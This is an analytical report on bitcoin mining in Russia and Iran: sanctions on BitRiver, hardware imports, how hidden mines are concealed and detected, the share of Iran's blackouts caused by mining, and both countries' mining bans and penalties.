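Manufacturers kept selling machines directly to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. At a 2023 conference, Ethan Vera of Luxor said that more machines were flowing into Russia than anywhere else. That year Bitmain listed a Moscow office on its website and advertised a meet-up in Russia, then removed the page. An anonymous source told CoinDesk that Bitmain was looking for intermediaries to serve the Russian market, and another said that it was already selling there through companies with different names. In MicroBT's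 public chat group, staff replied to Russian miners who asked about repairs. Both manufacturers declined to comment, so the size of their sales is unknown.

Ordinary data centers in Russia have had more trouble getting equipment. Many use Western-brand computers, which Russian dealers bring in without the manufacturers' permission under a government scheme called parallel import. In May 2026 the industry ministry took about two dozen brands off the permitted list, and data centers' costs rose, according to ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД* (2026).

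### The American sanctions on BitRiver

On 20 April 2022, eight weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the U.S. Treasury sanctioned BitRiver, the first mining company it had sanctioned. The Treasury argued that Russian mining companies help Russia earn money from its natural resources by selling mining capacity abroad. It acknowledged that Russia's energy and cold climate give it an advantage, but said that its miners "rely on imported computer equipment and fiat payments, which makes them vulnerable to sanctions". Fiat payments are made in government-issued money.

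The Treasury sanctioned Bitriver AG, a Swiss holding company that had taken over legal ownership of BitRiver's assets in 2021, and ten of its Russian subsidiaries. The legal ground was that Bitriver AG operated in Russia's technology sector. The Treasury announced the sanctions alongside measures against sanctions evasion, but it did not accuse BitRiver of helping anyone evade sanctions. Runets replied that BitRiver had never served Russian government institutions or companies already under sanctions, and that Washington wanted to help American miners, according to Data Center Knowledge's *U.S. Crypto-Mining Company Sells Gear Stuck in Russia to Avoid Sanction*. The legal ground would have applied even if Runets was right about BitRiver's customers.

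The sanctions froze any BitRiver property in the United States or held by Americans. They also prohibited Americans from doing business with the company, and anyone else from doing so through the United States. The same rules apply automatically to any company that is at least half owned by BitRiver. According to Kommersant, the group included more than 70 companies by 2026, so a cautious supplier would have had to check who owned each buyer.

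The announcement did not prohibit Chinese manufacturers from selling machines to other Russian miners. David Carlisle of Elliptic, a former Treasury official, told CoinDesk in 2023 that no sanctions on Russia completely prohibited involvement in mining. He said the main risks were dealing with BitRiver and paying state banks and companies. A manufacturer that sold to BitRiver, even without using dollars, risked being sanctioned too. In the same announcement, the Treasury sanctioned a lawyer for supporting a Russian businessman already under sanctions.

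The Treasury also sanctioned Transkapitalbank, which it accused of processing dollar payments for sanctioned clients and trying to set up a settlement hub in Asia that avoided Western banks. The Treasury did not connect the bank to mining, but losing such channels makes it harder for any Russian importer to pay a Chinese supplier.

### What BitRiver's customers and suppliers did

BitRiver had hosted machines for investors from the United States, Japan, Brazil, Lithuania, India, Poland and China, according to CoinShares' *BitRiver’s bust and the emerging Russian crypto order*. The Treasury announced a licence that gave Transkapitalbank's customers time to wind down their business, but it announced no such licence for BitRiver's customers.

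Compass Mining, a Texas company that placed small investors' machines in other companies' data centers, looked for Russian buyers for about $30 million of hardware in Siberia. It had 12 MW of machines there, belonging to around 2,000 customers, according to The Block's *US crypto miner Compass selling $30 million of equipment in Russia* (2022). At 3.25 kW per machine, that would be about 3,700 machines worth around $8,000 each. Compass expected to recover most of its customers' money, but in January 2023 some customers sued the company for more than $1.75 million, alleging that it had not tried to get their machines back from BitRiver, according to ForkLog's *Compass Mining asked to return $1.75 million for equipment located in Russia*.

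Compass also redirected another 10 MW of machines meant for Russia to North America. This is the clearest case of the sanctions keeping hardware out of the country, and it involved only about 3,000 machines. The 12 MW of machines already in Siberia could keep running for new owners, so the sanctions cost American investors money without necessarily reducing Russia's hashrate.

The Japanese financial group SBI also left BitRiver, but most European and American miners stayed in Russia, according to CoinDesk. Sergey Arestov, the head of BitRiver's competitor BitCluster, said that Chinese miners were "happy to take their place" where Western miners left. Arestov had an interest in making Russia look attractive, but BitRiver's growth from about 300 MW in mid-2022 to 533 MW in 2024 shows that it found customers or bought machines for itself.

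BitRiver could also compete for import contracts while under sanctions. According to Kommersant, it won tenders in 2023 and 2024 to supply companies in the En+ group with about 2 billion rubles' worth of mining machines. En+ was itself under American sanctions until 2019, so one might have expected it to avoid a sanctioned supplier.

### Did sanctions make machines more expensive, later or worse?

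Russia's growth leaves little room for a serious shortage of machines. BitRiver estimated that Russian miners were using 1 GW in the first quarter of 2023, a year after the invasion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Becomes World’s Second-Largest Crypto Miner* (2023). At 30 J/TH, that is about 33 EH/s. Luxor put Russia at 125 EH/s at the end of 2024. The difference is 92 EH/s:

92,000,000 TH/s ÷ 100 to 190 TH/s per machine ≈ 480,000 to 920,000 machines

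Moving that many machines would take 400 to 700 planeloads like those that landed in Irkutsk in 2022. Even if the true figure was twice BitRiver's estimate, Russia would have needed at least 300,000 machines in less than two years. A trade of this size must be mostly ordinary commercial freight.

The evidence on prices is weaker. In late 2022 Russian dealers said machine prices had fallen by nearly 20% between August and October, according to ForkLog. Komaromi and colleagues found that prices were falling worldwide that year, so the drop doesn't rule out an effect of sanctions on what Russians paid. A fair test would compare the price of the same model in Moscow and in China at the same time.

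Russian miners could have afforded to pay extra for machines because hosting was cheaper in Russia. In 2023 it cost 5 to 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour there, compared with about 8 cents in the United States, according to CoinDesk. A 3.25 kW machine running all year would therefore have cost $710 to $850 less to host in Russia. A buyer who overpaid by 25% on a $3,000 machine, or $750, would have recovered the extra in about a year. The savings have since shrunk because the price of Russian grid power has risen above 6 cents.

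Some deliveries failed, including machines for which an En+ subsidiary had prepaid BitRiver. Prosecutors put the alleged fraud against En+ companies at 1 billion rubles, according to BFM.ru's *Основателю BitRiver Игорю Рунцу предъявили обвинение в мошенничестве на 1 млрд рублей* (2026). But Kommersant's source blames BitRiver's low bids and a value-added tax bill of about 400 million rubles, not sanctions. The source also says that buyers of mining machines usually paid the full price in advance with no guarantee, so an importer short of cash could easily get into trouble. Late deliveries are common elsewhere too. In the Cambridge survey, whose respondents were mostly American, 45% of firms said logistical problems such as machine shortages and delays seriously limited their growth.

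Russian miners can get recent models. Russia's Federal Tax Service used an Antminer T21 (190 TH/s, about 19 J/TH) in a worked example of how to calculate tax for January 2025. The model had been on the market for about a year, and the tax service presumably expected miners to own it.

The average machine is probably older. Alexander Lozben, head of the mining company Interhash, told Kommersant in May 2026 that Russian miners used to buy the best-value machines instead of the newest ones, and that many of the machines they bought no longer break even. This choice made sense when power was cheap, and miners might have made it even without sanctions.

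Official power figures seem to contradict Lozben. The energy ministry estimates the installed capacity of Russian mines at 2.3 to 2.7 GW, according to the same article. If those mines produced the 170 EH/s that Luxor estimated for the second quarter of 2026, their machines would average 14 to 16 J/TH, much more efficient than the worldwide average of about 20 J/TH. More likely, the ministry's estimate omits unregistered mines or Luxor's estimate is too high.

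Philpot, writing for Luxor, blames sanctions and regulatory uncertainty for the recent lack of growth in Russian mining, but does not separate their effects. Power prices and the strong ruble explain much of it without sanctions, because they make new machines a poor investment for a Russian business even when it can easily import them.

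## How unlicensed mines are hidden and found

A modern mining machine draws about 3 kW day and night and turns nearly all of it into heat, which loud fans blow out. An unlicensed miner has to hide the power use, heat and noise, and may also want to hide the internet connection to the mining pool. Most of what outsiders know about how miners do this comes from official accounts of raids, which cover only the mines that were found.

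### Factories, homes and forests

Akbar Hasan Beklu, then head of the power distribution company in Iran's Tehran province, said most illegal miners pass their sites off as industrial premises to get cheap electricity, according to MEXC's *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*. In 2026 the same company reported finding 808 unlicensed machines, about 90% of them in the industrial sector, according to IRIB News.

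A factory can hide a mine because it already has a heavy-duty power connection and is expected to be noisy. According to *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (Shakoor, 2024), some owners shut down production lines that earn less than mining and run mining machines instead, or mine on holidays. The electricity bill then barely changes, so an inspector would have to notice that the factory was producing less with the same amount of power.

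Mines can also turn up inside a large company's own buildings. In October 2026 security staff at a subsidiary of the Russian car maker UAZ found one in the basement of a production building, according to CNews. It had cost the plant about a million rubles ($12,000).

Other miners interfere with the meter or bypass it. In a house in Urmia, in northwestern Iran, inspectors found three machines running off a tap behind an old mechanical meter, according to Kurdpress. In a hangar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, the grid company Rosseti Sibir found 150 machines and a meter altered to record too little. The company put the loss at about 5,000 MWh over roughly half a year, or 7.6 kW per machine. That is more than twice the usual draw, so official loss figures are a poor guide to the size of a mine. The company may have based its estimate on the capacity of the connection.

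Beklu also said that miners dig tunnels, bury machines and tap subsidised industrial lines. The newspaper Kayhan reported that inspectors found 41 machines in one house in Shushtar, in southwestern Iran. The power company says one machine uses as much electricity as ten homes, so the 41 machines would have used as much as 410 homes. The Moscow region's energy ministry lists common hiding places as basements, attics, empty flats, balconies and office server rooms, where mining machines pass for ordinary servers. In blocks without individual meters, neighbours share the cost of the miner's electricity.

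Around the Siberian city of Irkutsk, the local grid company says mining has "moved into the forests" in an organised way, according to SIA.ru's *Под Иркутском нашли «лесную» майнинг-ферму с ущербом более 1 млн*. By 30 October 2026 it had found nine forest sites that year, and police had seized just over 110 machines from them, as Kommersant reports. The miners wire their machines straight to the nearest power line and hide them in simple ways:

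- Near the village of Stolbova, 12 machines sat under a camouflage net, according to Gazeta.Ru.
- At Khomutovo, six were in a pit under boards and 12 in acoustic boxes, according to Pravda.ru's *Fazendas de criptomoedas em Irkutsk usavam fossos e caixas acústicas*.
- Near Kuda, 18 were in six soundproof boxes, 3.5 km from the village.

On 25 November the grid company reported another 17 machines in five soundproof boxes in a settlement of country houses, according to AiF. The similar boxes might mean that one group ran several sites, but anyone who wanted to muffle the fans might build similar boxes. These sites have no customer account, so police who seize the machines may not know who owns them. In the November case, police were still looking for the organisers.

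Miners hide their internet connection with a virtual private network (VPN), which also causes hashrate maps to place some of them in the wrong country. Shakoor explains that a mining machine usually cannot run a VPN itself, so the owner sets it up on the router. Miners choose a service with a fixed IP address because a change of address can interrupt their work with the mining pool.

A satellite link avoids Iranian internet providers. ILNA reported that inspectors found 110 machines and a terminal for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, in a commercial unit in Tehran. According to *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026), Iranian police seized 7,556 mining machines and 997 Starlink terminals in four months. Those totals don't show how many of the terminals served mines, and many Iranians have other reasons to want an uncensored connection.

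### Finding a mine from its electricity

A power company can catch miners who bypass the meter by comparing the power it sends into a line with the power its customers' meters record. Shakoor describes how this works. The company puts a reference meter at the head of the line and reads it at the same moment as all the customers' meters:

unexplained power = power entering the line − total of customers' readings − normal losses

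The wires always lose some power as heat, and the company can't predict the loss exactly. If its estimate can be off by 3% of the load, the error on a line that carries 5 MW can reach 150 kW, enough to hide several 30 kW mines. On a neighbourhood transformer that supplies 300 kW, the error is at most 9 kW, so a single 30 kW mine stands out. The method therefore works best close to the customer, where it also needs the most meters. It requires every customer to have a smart meter with an accurate clock. IRIB News reports 41,000 requests for smart meters in Tehran province, a small number for a province of millions.

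Sometimes a site's electricity use is obviously too high for the activity there. In the Irkutsk region, the grid company's equipment recorded unusually high consumption at an abandoned petrol station where only a watchman was present. Inspectors found ten machines drawing more than 27 kW that bypassed the meter, according to Kommersant.

Miners who use their own metered supply are easier to find. An average Iranian home uses 265 kWh a month and a mining machine uses 2,650, so one machine raises a household's consumption elevenfold. Comparing each customer's use with the same period a year earlier catches these beginners, according to Shakoor.

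Other customers are harder to classify. In *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*, Amiri and Askari (2022) worked with data from the power company in Markazi province, southwest of Tehran. They note that many normal customers behave much like those with hidden machines. Shakoor says water pumps and electric heaters often cause false alarms.

*Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri, 2025) tested several computer methods on meter readings taken every 15 minutes from 58 Markazi customers. The best method that learned from known cases classified 85% of the customers correctly, and the best that did not use known cases classified 74% correctly. But 41 of the 58 were miners, so labelling every customer a miner would have been correct for 71% of them.

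Miners are rare among ordinary customers, which makes them much harder to identify. Suppose one customer in 1,000 mines and a test correctly classifies 85% of miners and 85% of everyone else. Out of a million customers, it would flag 850 miners and nearly 150,000 customers who don't mine. A power company can use such a test to narrow its search, but it needs other evidence before it sends inspectors.

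The shape of the electric current could help reveal a mine. *Investigating the Cryptocurrency Mining Loads High Penetration Impact on Electric Power Grid* reports that a sample mining machine distorted the current beyond permitted limits. A simple electric heater doesn't do this, so a sensor at the customer's connection could in principle tell the two apart. Shakoor warns that the signals of many devices merge further up the line, and that some other heavy equipment produces a similar signal.

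Tavanir watches national demand at night. Kayhan reported that consumption between 1 and 6 a.m. had risen by more than 10%, and that officials blamed hidden miners for much of the increase. That rise is weak evidence of how much mining there is, because hot nights and factories that move work out of peak hours also raise night-time demand.

### Heat, noise and paid tips

Russian grid companies use thermal cameras to find hidden mines. In January 2025 the head of the grid company in Dagestan, in the North Caucasus, said a drone with a thermal camera had located a mine that had taken 359,000 kWh from a power line, according to Gazeta.Ru. That is enough to run 25 machines for about six months. The company evidently knew that someone was stealing power and used the drone to find the thief. In Yekaterinburg, staff with a thermal camera traced an illegal connection at a transformer station to machines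 in a garage, according to URA.RU. Searching a whole province this way would be much harder, because many buildings give off heat.

Neighbours notice noise, warm walls, misted windows and voltage drops. Iran International reports that one Iranian mine caused voltage drops across an area, leading residents to complain. A Tehran power company asked customers to report unusual noises, according to Energy Press' *24,000 illegal miners were collected in Tehran Province*.

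Tavanir pays for such tips. Its official in charge of mining, Hadi Sefidmou, called public reports one of the most effective ways to find machines, according to ILNA. The reward is 3 million toman for each of the first ten machines, 2 million for each of the next ten and 1.5 million for each one after that. Kayhan had earlier reported a ceiling of 300 million toman. If that ceiling still applies, the reward stops growing at 187 machines, although the owners of larger sites are probably more dangerous to report.

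Some discoveries happen by chance. In Pardis, near Tehran, workers installing meters noticed an unauthorised electricity supply in a home that looked like a workshop, and inspectors then found ten mining machines drawing 28 kW, according to IRIB News. In neighbouring Alborz province, power company staff stopped a vehicle carrying 26 machines.

Figures from Tehran province conflict on how long a mine runs before someone finds it. The 808 machines had used more than 22 million kWh, or about ten months of continuous running each. The same company also reported 2.7 million kWh for 709 machines, or about six weeks each. The lower figure may include only the electricity that the company could document.

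### How big the discovered sites are

Sefidmou told the Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state news agency, that Tavanir had found 18,360 machines at 2,146 sites since March 2026. These are the most detailed national figures. WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining* gives Beklu's earlier count for Tehran province. Digital Money Box's *Iran Continues Crackdown on Illegal Crypto Mining, Seizes Hundreds of Mining Rigs*, a less reliable source, gives a running total that seems to date from late 2021.

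| Sites found | Number of sites | Machines | Power | Average site | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 18 months to January 2021 | 1,620 | – | 250 MW | 154 kW | TRT World |
| Iran, total by about late 2021 | 5,756 | 221,390 | – | 38 machines | Digital Money Box |
| Alborz province, March to June 2025 | 26 | 168 | – | 6 machines | Iran International |
| Tehran province, Beklu's count | 104 | 1,465 | 3.4 MW | 14 machines, 32 kW | WANA |
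| Tehran province, 2026 | 34 | 709 | – | 21 machines | IRIB News |
| Iran, from March 2026 | 2,146 | 18,360 | 60 MW | 9 machines, 28 kW | Young Journalists Club |
| Forests near Irkutsk, January to October 2026 | 9 | just over 110 | – | 12 machines | Kommersant |

The average Iranian site in these figures has shrunk since 2021. Miners may have split up their machines to avoid attention, or inspectors may have found the largest sites first. The 2021 average may also be too high. If the 45,000 seized machines, which used 95 MW, came from the same 1,620 sites, the average was only 59 kW. Omid Alavi, who ran a mining services firm, suspected that officials were counting one or two machines as a "farm", but even at 59 kW the average site had more than 20 machines.

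The running totals are also hard to reconcile. Tavanir had seized more than 240,000 machines by February 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). That is only about 20,000 more than the total from late 2021, although Kayhan reports 19,500 seizures in a single recent year. Either the raids nearly stopped for a few years or the totals cover different things.

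The machines are also spread unevenly across sites, which an average doesn't show. Of the sites found since March 2026, the 144 with industrial connections made up only 7% of the total but held 30% of the machines, or about 39 each. The rest averaged six. Inspectors who overlook even a few large sites therefore miss a large share of the machines.

### Why so few of the machines turn up

By the official count, there are 427,000 machines, and 95% of them, or about 406,000, are unlicensed. Those would fill about 29,000 sites at the Tehran average of 14 machines per site, or more than 45,000 at the 2026 national average of nine. Kayhan reports that Tavanir found over 22,000 machines in most of one year, about 5% of the supposed total. At that rate, finding them all would take almost 20 years, even if nobody replaced them.

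Iran could have 29,000 small sites, which would be one for every 3,000 people in a country of about 90 million. Tavanir could test this by putting reference meters on a random sample of neighbourhood transformers and counting how many carry a steady load that no customer is paying for. The sample would be random so that it included places where nobody has complained.

Large sites that inspectors don't reach could also hold many of the missing machines. In another Young Journalists Club report, Sefidmou described a raid on an industrial park where people fought with officers and fired at them. The officers seized nearly 600 machines, about 40% of the illegal equipment by Sefidmou's estimate, but the park's power use fell by about 60% while they were there. Sefidmou concluded that miners had switched off many other machines before the officers could find them. By these figures, the park had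 about 1,500 machines drawing nearly 5 MW, and the officers missed about 900 of them. Some factories may also have stopped work during the raid, which would make the true number smaller.

This park was far larger than the average discovered site, and the officers had a court order. Sites with official protection would never appear in the statistics. Substation records could reveal them, because a large mine adds a constant load through nights and holidays. A list of the military and religious premises that receive free power, with the amount each uses, could also reveal them.

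The official count may also be too high. Sefidmou has put the number of unlicensed machines at more than 500,000, and IntelliNews reports an estimate of three times the 240,000 already seized, or 720,000. These figures can't all be right for the same period, and none comes with an explanation of how officials reached it. Import records and a published method would make the estimates easier to check.

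Tavanir could also estimate the total from its own raids. Suppose tips lead to 100 sites in a province, analysis of meter data leads to 80, and 20 sites are on both lists. Tips therefore found a quarter of the sites that the meter data revealed. If they also found a quarter of all sites, the province has about 400. The estimate would be too low if some mines are hard to find by either method, as a quiet one that bypasses its meter might be. It would still be better evidence than a seizure total, and Tavanir would only need to record how it found each site.

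Seizure totals depend on where inspectors look and whom they are able to raid. A large mine is easier to detect because it makes more noise and uses more power, but its owners can afford better cover and perhaps protection from officials. The average seized site could therefore be larger or smaller than the average hidden one. Such figures also reveal little about the total. In the Irkutsk region, software from the telecoms company MTS flagged roughly 18,000 cases of mining in 2025, many of them presumably in homes. The nine sites found in the region's forests mainly reflect where the grid company checks its lines.

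The industrial park and the small sites in the table suggest that Iran has very many mines with a few machines each and some much larger clusters that inspectors rarely reach. The count of 427,000 could still be well above the true number.

### Hiding from the utility, the state or foreigners

A miner who steals power mainly has to hide the theft from the power company. Miners can avoid the company altogether by generating electricity on site, as the Russian oil-field mines do. But the national government can still find such a mine through its fuel supply, customs records, police informants or internet traffic. Sefidmou says Tavanir already works with the security and intelligence agencies.

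Parts of a government may disagree about a mine or not know about it, as happened with the Chinese farm in the Aras free zone. If a country's leaders protect a site, the power company can supply it openly and the police are not a threat. The site needs to hide only from foreign observers and from local people who might tell them about it. A video helped make the licensed Rafsanjan farm famous.

Satellites are the obvious tool for foreign observers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW. Their evidence is a single test, in which a computer program recognised every data center above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The main clue is large cooling equipment beside a fairly small building.

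That threshold may not hold for mines, many of which are cooled only by blowing outside air through the building. Rows of fans and containers might make a mine easier to recognise than a data center, but an old factory might hide it completely. If 10 MW is roughly right, satellites would miss all the average sites in the table, since it would take about 300 average Tehran sites to reach 10 MW. BitRiver's 100 MW site at Bratsk and the 60 MW Rafsanjan farm should be visible.

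Thermal images can show whether a large site is running. SatVu (2025), a British satellite company, released a thermal image, with a resolution of about 3.5 metres, of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* identifies the likely site as a mine that uses about 700 MW, more than ten times Rafsanjan's documented use. The satellite's camera later failed, according to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*. The mine's location was already known, so the image does not show that satellites can find a hidden one.

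Researchers have found mines in the United States mostly through public sources. *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems* (Gill, Stinner and Tyrell, 2026) identified 165 sites from company websites, stock market filings and news reports. The 112 confirmed as running averaged 82.5 MW. *The Environmental Burden of the United States' Bitcoin Mining Boom* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used a list of the 34 largest mines that The New York Times had compiled from public statements and interviews. The newspaper then used satellite images and land records to find the exact locations. A protected site in Iran or Russia would have no stock market filings to start from.

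Foreign observers also lack the tools that work best for a power company. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring electricity use requires the utility's cooperation, and that aircraft need permission to enter the country's airspace. Even in power records, a steady 10 MW load could be a smelter, a chemical plant or a mine. They think even a 10 to 100 MW site could escape notice if a state actively hid it, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

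A working factory would be good cover at that scale too. The 3,000 Chinese-owned machines in an Iranian steel plant probably used between 4 and 10 MW. A steel plant already looks hot on a thermal image and has its own heavy power lines. Noise complaints led to that mine's closure, but a government that wanted to protect a mine could ignore them.

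## Power shortages and mining bans

Iran and Russia both legalised mining and later ordered legal miners to switch off when electricity ran short. Iran shuts down licensed mines across the whole country for part of each year. Russia bans mining in particular areas until 2031 or 2032 and allows it elsewhere.

### Iran's shutdowns since 2019

Iranian officials blamed miners for straining the grid before the cabinet legalised mining. In June 2019 they attributed an unusual 7% rise in electricity use to unlicensed machines, according to Sinaiee. They banned miners from using subsidised industrial power and said they had seized about 1,000 machines at two derelict factories in Yazd province.

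In January 2021, power cuts hit Tehran and other cities. Homes were burning so much natural gas for heat that power stations ran short and switched to mazut, a dirty fuel oil that left major cities in thick smog. TRT World reports that officials tried to halt mining until further notice, and the licensed Rafsanjan farm was among the sites that closed. A spokesman for the power distributor in the city of Mashhad said the rolling cuts were preventing much wider ones.

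Iran's first nationwide mining ban with fixed dates ran from 26 May to 22 September 2021. President Hassan Rouhani announced it after blackouts in several large cities, which officials blamed on mining, increased manufacturing and a drop in hydropower, according to Sykes. The ban changed the law only for the 50 licensed sites, because everyone else was already mining illegally. The licensed sites were drawing 209 MW, or about 0.3% of the 60,000 MW Iran could generate. The government also used spies to look for hidden machines.

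Licensed miners resumed work for about three months. Tully (2022), in *Bitcoin mining is being banned in countries across the globe*, reports that a second ban began on 28 December 2021 and was due to last until mid-March. Officials estimated at the time that mining was using 3% to 4% of the grid's power.

Tavanir's summer shutdown of licensed sites has since become routine, but it has not prevented severe shortages. In December 2024, after a summer with the worst heatwaves in fifty years, the government fully or partly closed schools, universities and offices in 27 of the 31 provinces. Many industrial estates lost power during the day.

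That month the energy minister, Abbas Aliabadi, promised a "considerable" cash reward to anyone who reported an illegal mine, though he said mining was not the only cause of the crisis. Tavanir later set a scale of payments per machine. The National reported that the deputy energy minister, Mostafa Rajabi Mashhadi, was still advertising the rewards in June 2026.

### The bill of December 2026

Sinaiee noted in 2024 that Iran had no law specifically against mining with subsidised power. In July 2026 Alireza Salimi, a member of parliament's presiding board, told ILNA that gaps in the law made it hard to punish miners. He said employees were mining in government offices and ministries. Other people, he said, had filled rented houses with machines, left the cooling on and gone abroad.

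Parliament voted on 2 September to fast-track a bill. The board's spokesman, Abbas Goudarzi, claimed that Iran had about 13,000 illegal farms and that some homeowners would rather house mining machines than tenants, according to Tabnak. On 2 December members approved the bill's outline by 185 votes to 7, with 4 abstentions, IRIB News reports. They approved its first article the same day.

Article 1 covers electricity, gas and subsidised liquid fuel, so a miner with a private generator can also break the law. IRIB News published the text, which sets these penalties:

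- A first offender pays for the energy at the export tariff, compensates the state for any damage and loses the machines. There is also a fine of two to four times the value of the energy, and the power or fuel supply stops for three to six months.
- A repeat offender faces a fine of three to five times the value of the energy, a prison sentence, or both. The supply stops for six months to a year. The prison term is more than six months and up to two years, according to HeadTopics, a news aggregator.
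- If the miner had no legal connection, the court assumes at least a year of use.
- A factory, farm or shop that hosts a mine pays the export tariff for six months after reconnection. Its business licence is suspended after a second offence and cancelled after a further one.

Owners who did not know about the mine keep their supply and their licence, and the miner pays a larger fine instead. Telecoms companies must give the energy and oil ministries data that could help find miners. Advertisements for machines may appear only on a portal that the industry ministry supervises.

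The fine comes on top of the energy bill, so a first offender pays three to five times the value of the energy in total. A year's electricity for an average machine is worth about $1,330 at the 2020 export-linked price. Someone caught after a year would owe $4,000 to $6,700, plus any damages, and lose the machine. At the hashprice of late November 2026, an unlicensed machine earns about $1,030 a year after electricity. Mining would therefore lose money on average only if inspectors caught between 15% and 26% of machines each year:

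$1,030 ÷ $6,700 ≈ 15%

$1,030 ÷ $4,000 ≈ 26%

By the official count, Tavanir finds about 5% of the machines a year. Even if Iran has only half as many machines as officials believe, the rate is 10%. At either rate, the fines alone would not make mining a bad bet, although losing a newer machine would add to the cost. A factory owner could worry much more about losing power for three months, because the lost production might cost far more than the fine.

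The new penalties were not yet in force in the first days of December, because parliament had not finished with the bill and the Guardian Council, which reviews all Iranian legislation, still had to clear it. Osman Salari, the spokesman for parliament's legal committee, said the bill also revises Article 5 of the 2017 law on the illegal use of utilities, according to Tabnak. Reports of the vote on 2 December mention only Article 1. Rajabi Mashhadi welcomed that vote but still spoke of completing the approval process and issuing the law, according to IRIB News.

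### Does mining cause Iran's blackouts?

In July 2025, Iranian officials blamed mining for 15% to 20% of the country's power shortage, Iran International reported. A Tavanir official said at the time that miners were using nearly 2,000 MW. Together, these figures imply a shortage of about 10,000 to 13,300 MW. The Middle East Forum puts the summer shortage at up to 25,000 MW, in which case 2,000 MW would be 8% of it.

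Parliament's own research center has a lower estimate of 930 to 1,200 MW, according to IRIB News. It calculates that the electricity miners use in the four hot months equals 14% of the shortfall. If it measured the shortfall over the same four months, the average gap was about 7,600 MW:

1,065 MW (the middle of the range) ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7,600 MW

Mining's share of the shortage therefore depends as much on how one measures the shortage as on how much power miners use. Iran's miners most likely used between 500 MW and 1,000 MW before the 2026 war, so the table includes both figures.

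| Power used for mining | Share of average summer gap (7,600 MW) | Share of worst winter gap (15,000 MW) | Share of worst summer gap (25,000 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| 1,000 MW | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| 2,000 MW | 26% | 13% | 8% |

Mining could account for 15% to 20% of the power gap on an average summer day, as officials say, if Tavanir's high estimate is right. On the worst days, when the longest blackouts are likely, turning off every mining machine would still leave more than 90% of the gap.

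The research center's 14% may also overstate how many summer blackouts the country would avoid without mining. Mining machines run all night, when demand is lower and the grid may have enough power. That electricity counts towards the 14%, but saving it would not prevent blackouts on a hot afternoon.

Winter shortages are different because power stations run out of fuel. Mining at night or in a mild October uses fuel that the country could have stored for January. The research center estimates that mining uses about 2 billion litres of fuel a year, worth around $1.5 billion. At 30 J/TH and the hashprice of late November 2026, 1,065 MW of mining would earn about $330 million a year. Even with machines twice as efficient, miners would earn less than half the fuel's value. If Iran could sell the fuel or use it elsewhere, this gap is a stronger argument against mining than the claim that mining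 causes the blackouts.

Mining can also cause local blackouts that national percentages do not show. Ten machines draw about 30 kW, a tenth of what a 300 kW neighbourhood transformer supplies. If the transformer is already near its limit, the machines could overload it while the rest of the city has power.

The shortages have causes besides mining, and experts blame old power plants and poor fuel storage. Gas heating leaves less gas for power stations in cold weather, and dams produce less electricity in dry years. The gas problem returned in late 2026, when Vice President Mohammad Jafar Ghaem-Panah warned that a shortage could restrict factories, power stations and households, according to Prime.

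Very cheap power gives customers of every kind little reason to save it. CoinGeek's *Illegal crypto mining threatens Iran's power grid* cites reports from late 2025 that the electricity for one bitcoin costs about $1,324 in Iran. The worldwide network uses nearly 1.2 million kWh per bitcoin, which implies a price of about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Mining is partly a result of the same subsidy that raises other demand, so a crackdown that leaves the price unchanged does not remove the incentive to mine.

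Miners say the government is using them as scapegoats. Omid Alavi told TRT World in January 2021 that mining used only 300 MW out of 60,000 MW, and that officials were taking advantage of the public's ignorance of cryptocurrency. He added that factories had to close too, including a friend's cement works. Alavi had a business to protect, and his 300 MW seems to cover only licensed mines. His highest figure for illegal mining is another 300 MW, which would bring the total to 1% of supply. But this comparison understates mining's part in the shortages, since 600 MW would be a larger share of a shortage than of the whole supply.

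Members of parliament heard a much more alarming comparison before they voted. IRIB News reported a calculation that 30 machines produce one bitcoin in a year and use 1.3 million kWh, as much as 440 homes in Tehran. That electricity use is close to the worldwide average per bitcoin. Salari shortened this to say that mining machines use as much electricity in an hour as 440 homes, without giving the number of machines. The 30 machines together draw only about 0.15 MW.

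Mining probably made Iran's shortages somewhat worse, but it did not cause them. Shutting down licensed mines cannot have eased the shortages much, because the power those mines used in 2021 equals less than 1% of the 25,000 MW shortfall Iran now has on its worst summer days.

### Russia's regional bans

Russia has enough electricity overall, but some regional grids do not. A region that risks a shortage has to request a ban under the 2024 mining law, and Moscow makes the final decision, according to DL News' *Bitcoin mining ban welcomed by power-depleted Russian regions*.

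| Area | When the ban applies | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Six republics in the North Caucasus and four Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine | All year from 1 January 2025 | 15 March 2031 |
| Southern Irkutsk region | 1 January to 15 March 2025, then all year from 7 April 2025 | 15 March 2031 |
| Parts of Buryatia and Zabaykalsky | Winters from January 2025, then all year from 1 April 2026 | 15 March 2031 |
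| Moscow, Moscow Region and parts of Kursk region | All year from 15 August 2026 | 31 December 2032 |

Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *С 15 августа запрет на майнинг начнет действовать еще в трех регионах* (2026) gives the start dates. It also gives 2031 as the end date for Moscow, but the decree quoted by Mail.ru gives 2032. Until August 2026, ten regions had a complete mining ban and three had a partial one. The addition of Moscow, its surrounding region and Kursk raised the totals to twelve complete bans and four partial bans, with Kursk's being partial.

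The Siberian bans started in winter because heating pushes up electricity demand then. The first ban lasted ten weeks, and the next winter's ban in Buryatia and Zabaykalsky began in mid-November, as TASS reports. The bans in both regions then became year-round, as the one in southern Irkutsk already had. The new rules cover 19 districts of Buryatia and 14 of Zabaykalsky, including both capitals, according to Acsour's *Five-Year Mining Ban in Buryatia and Trans-Baikal Region*.

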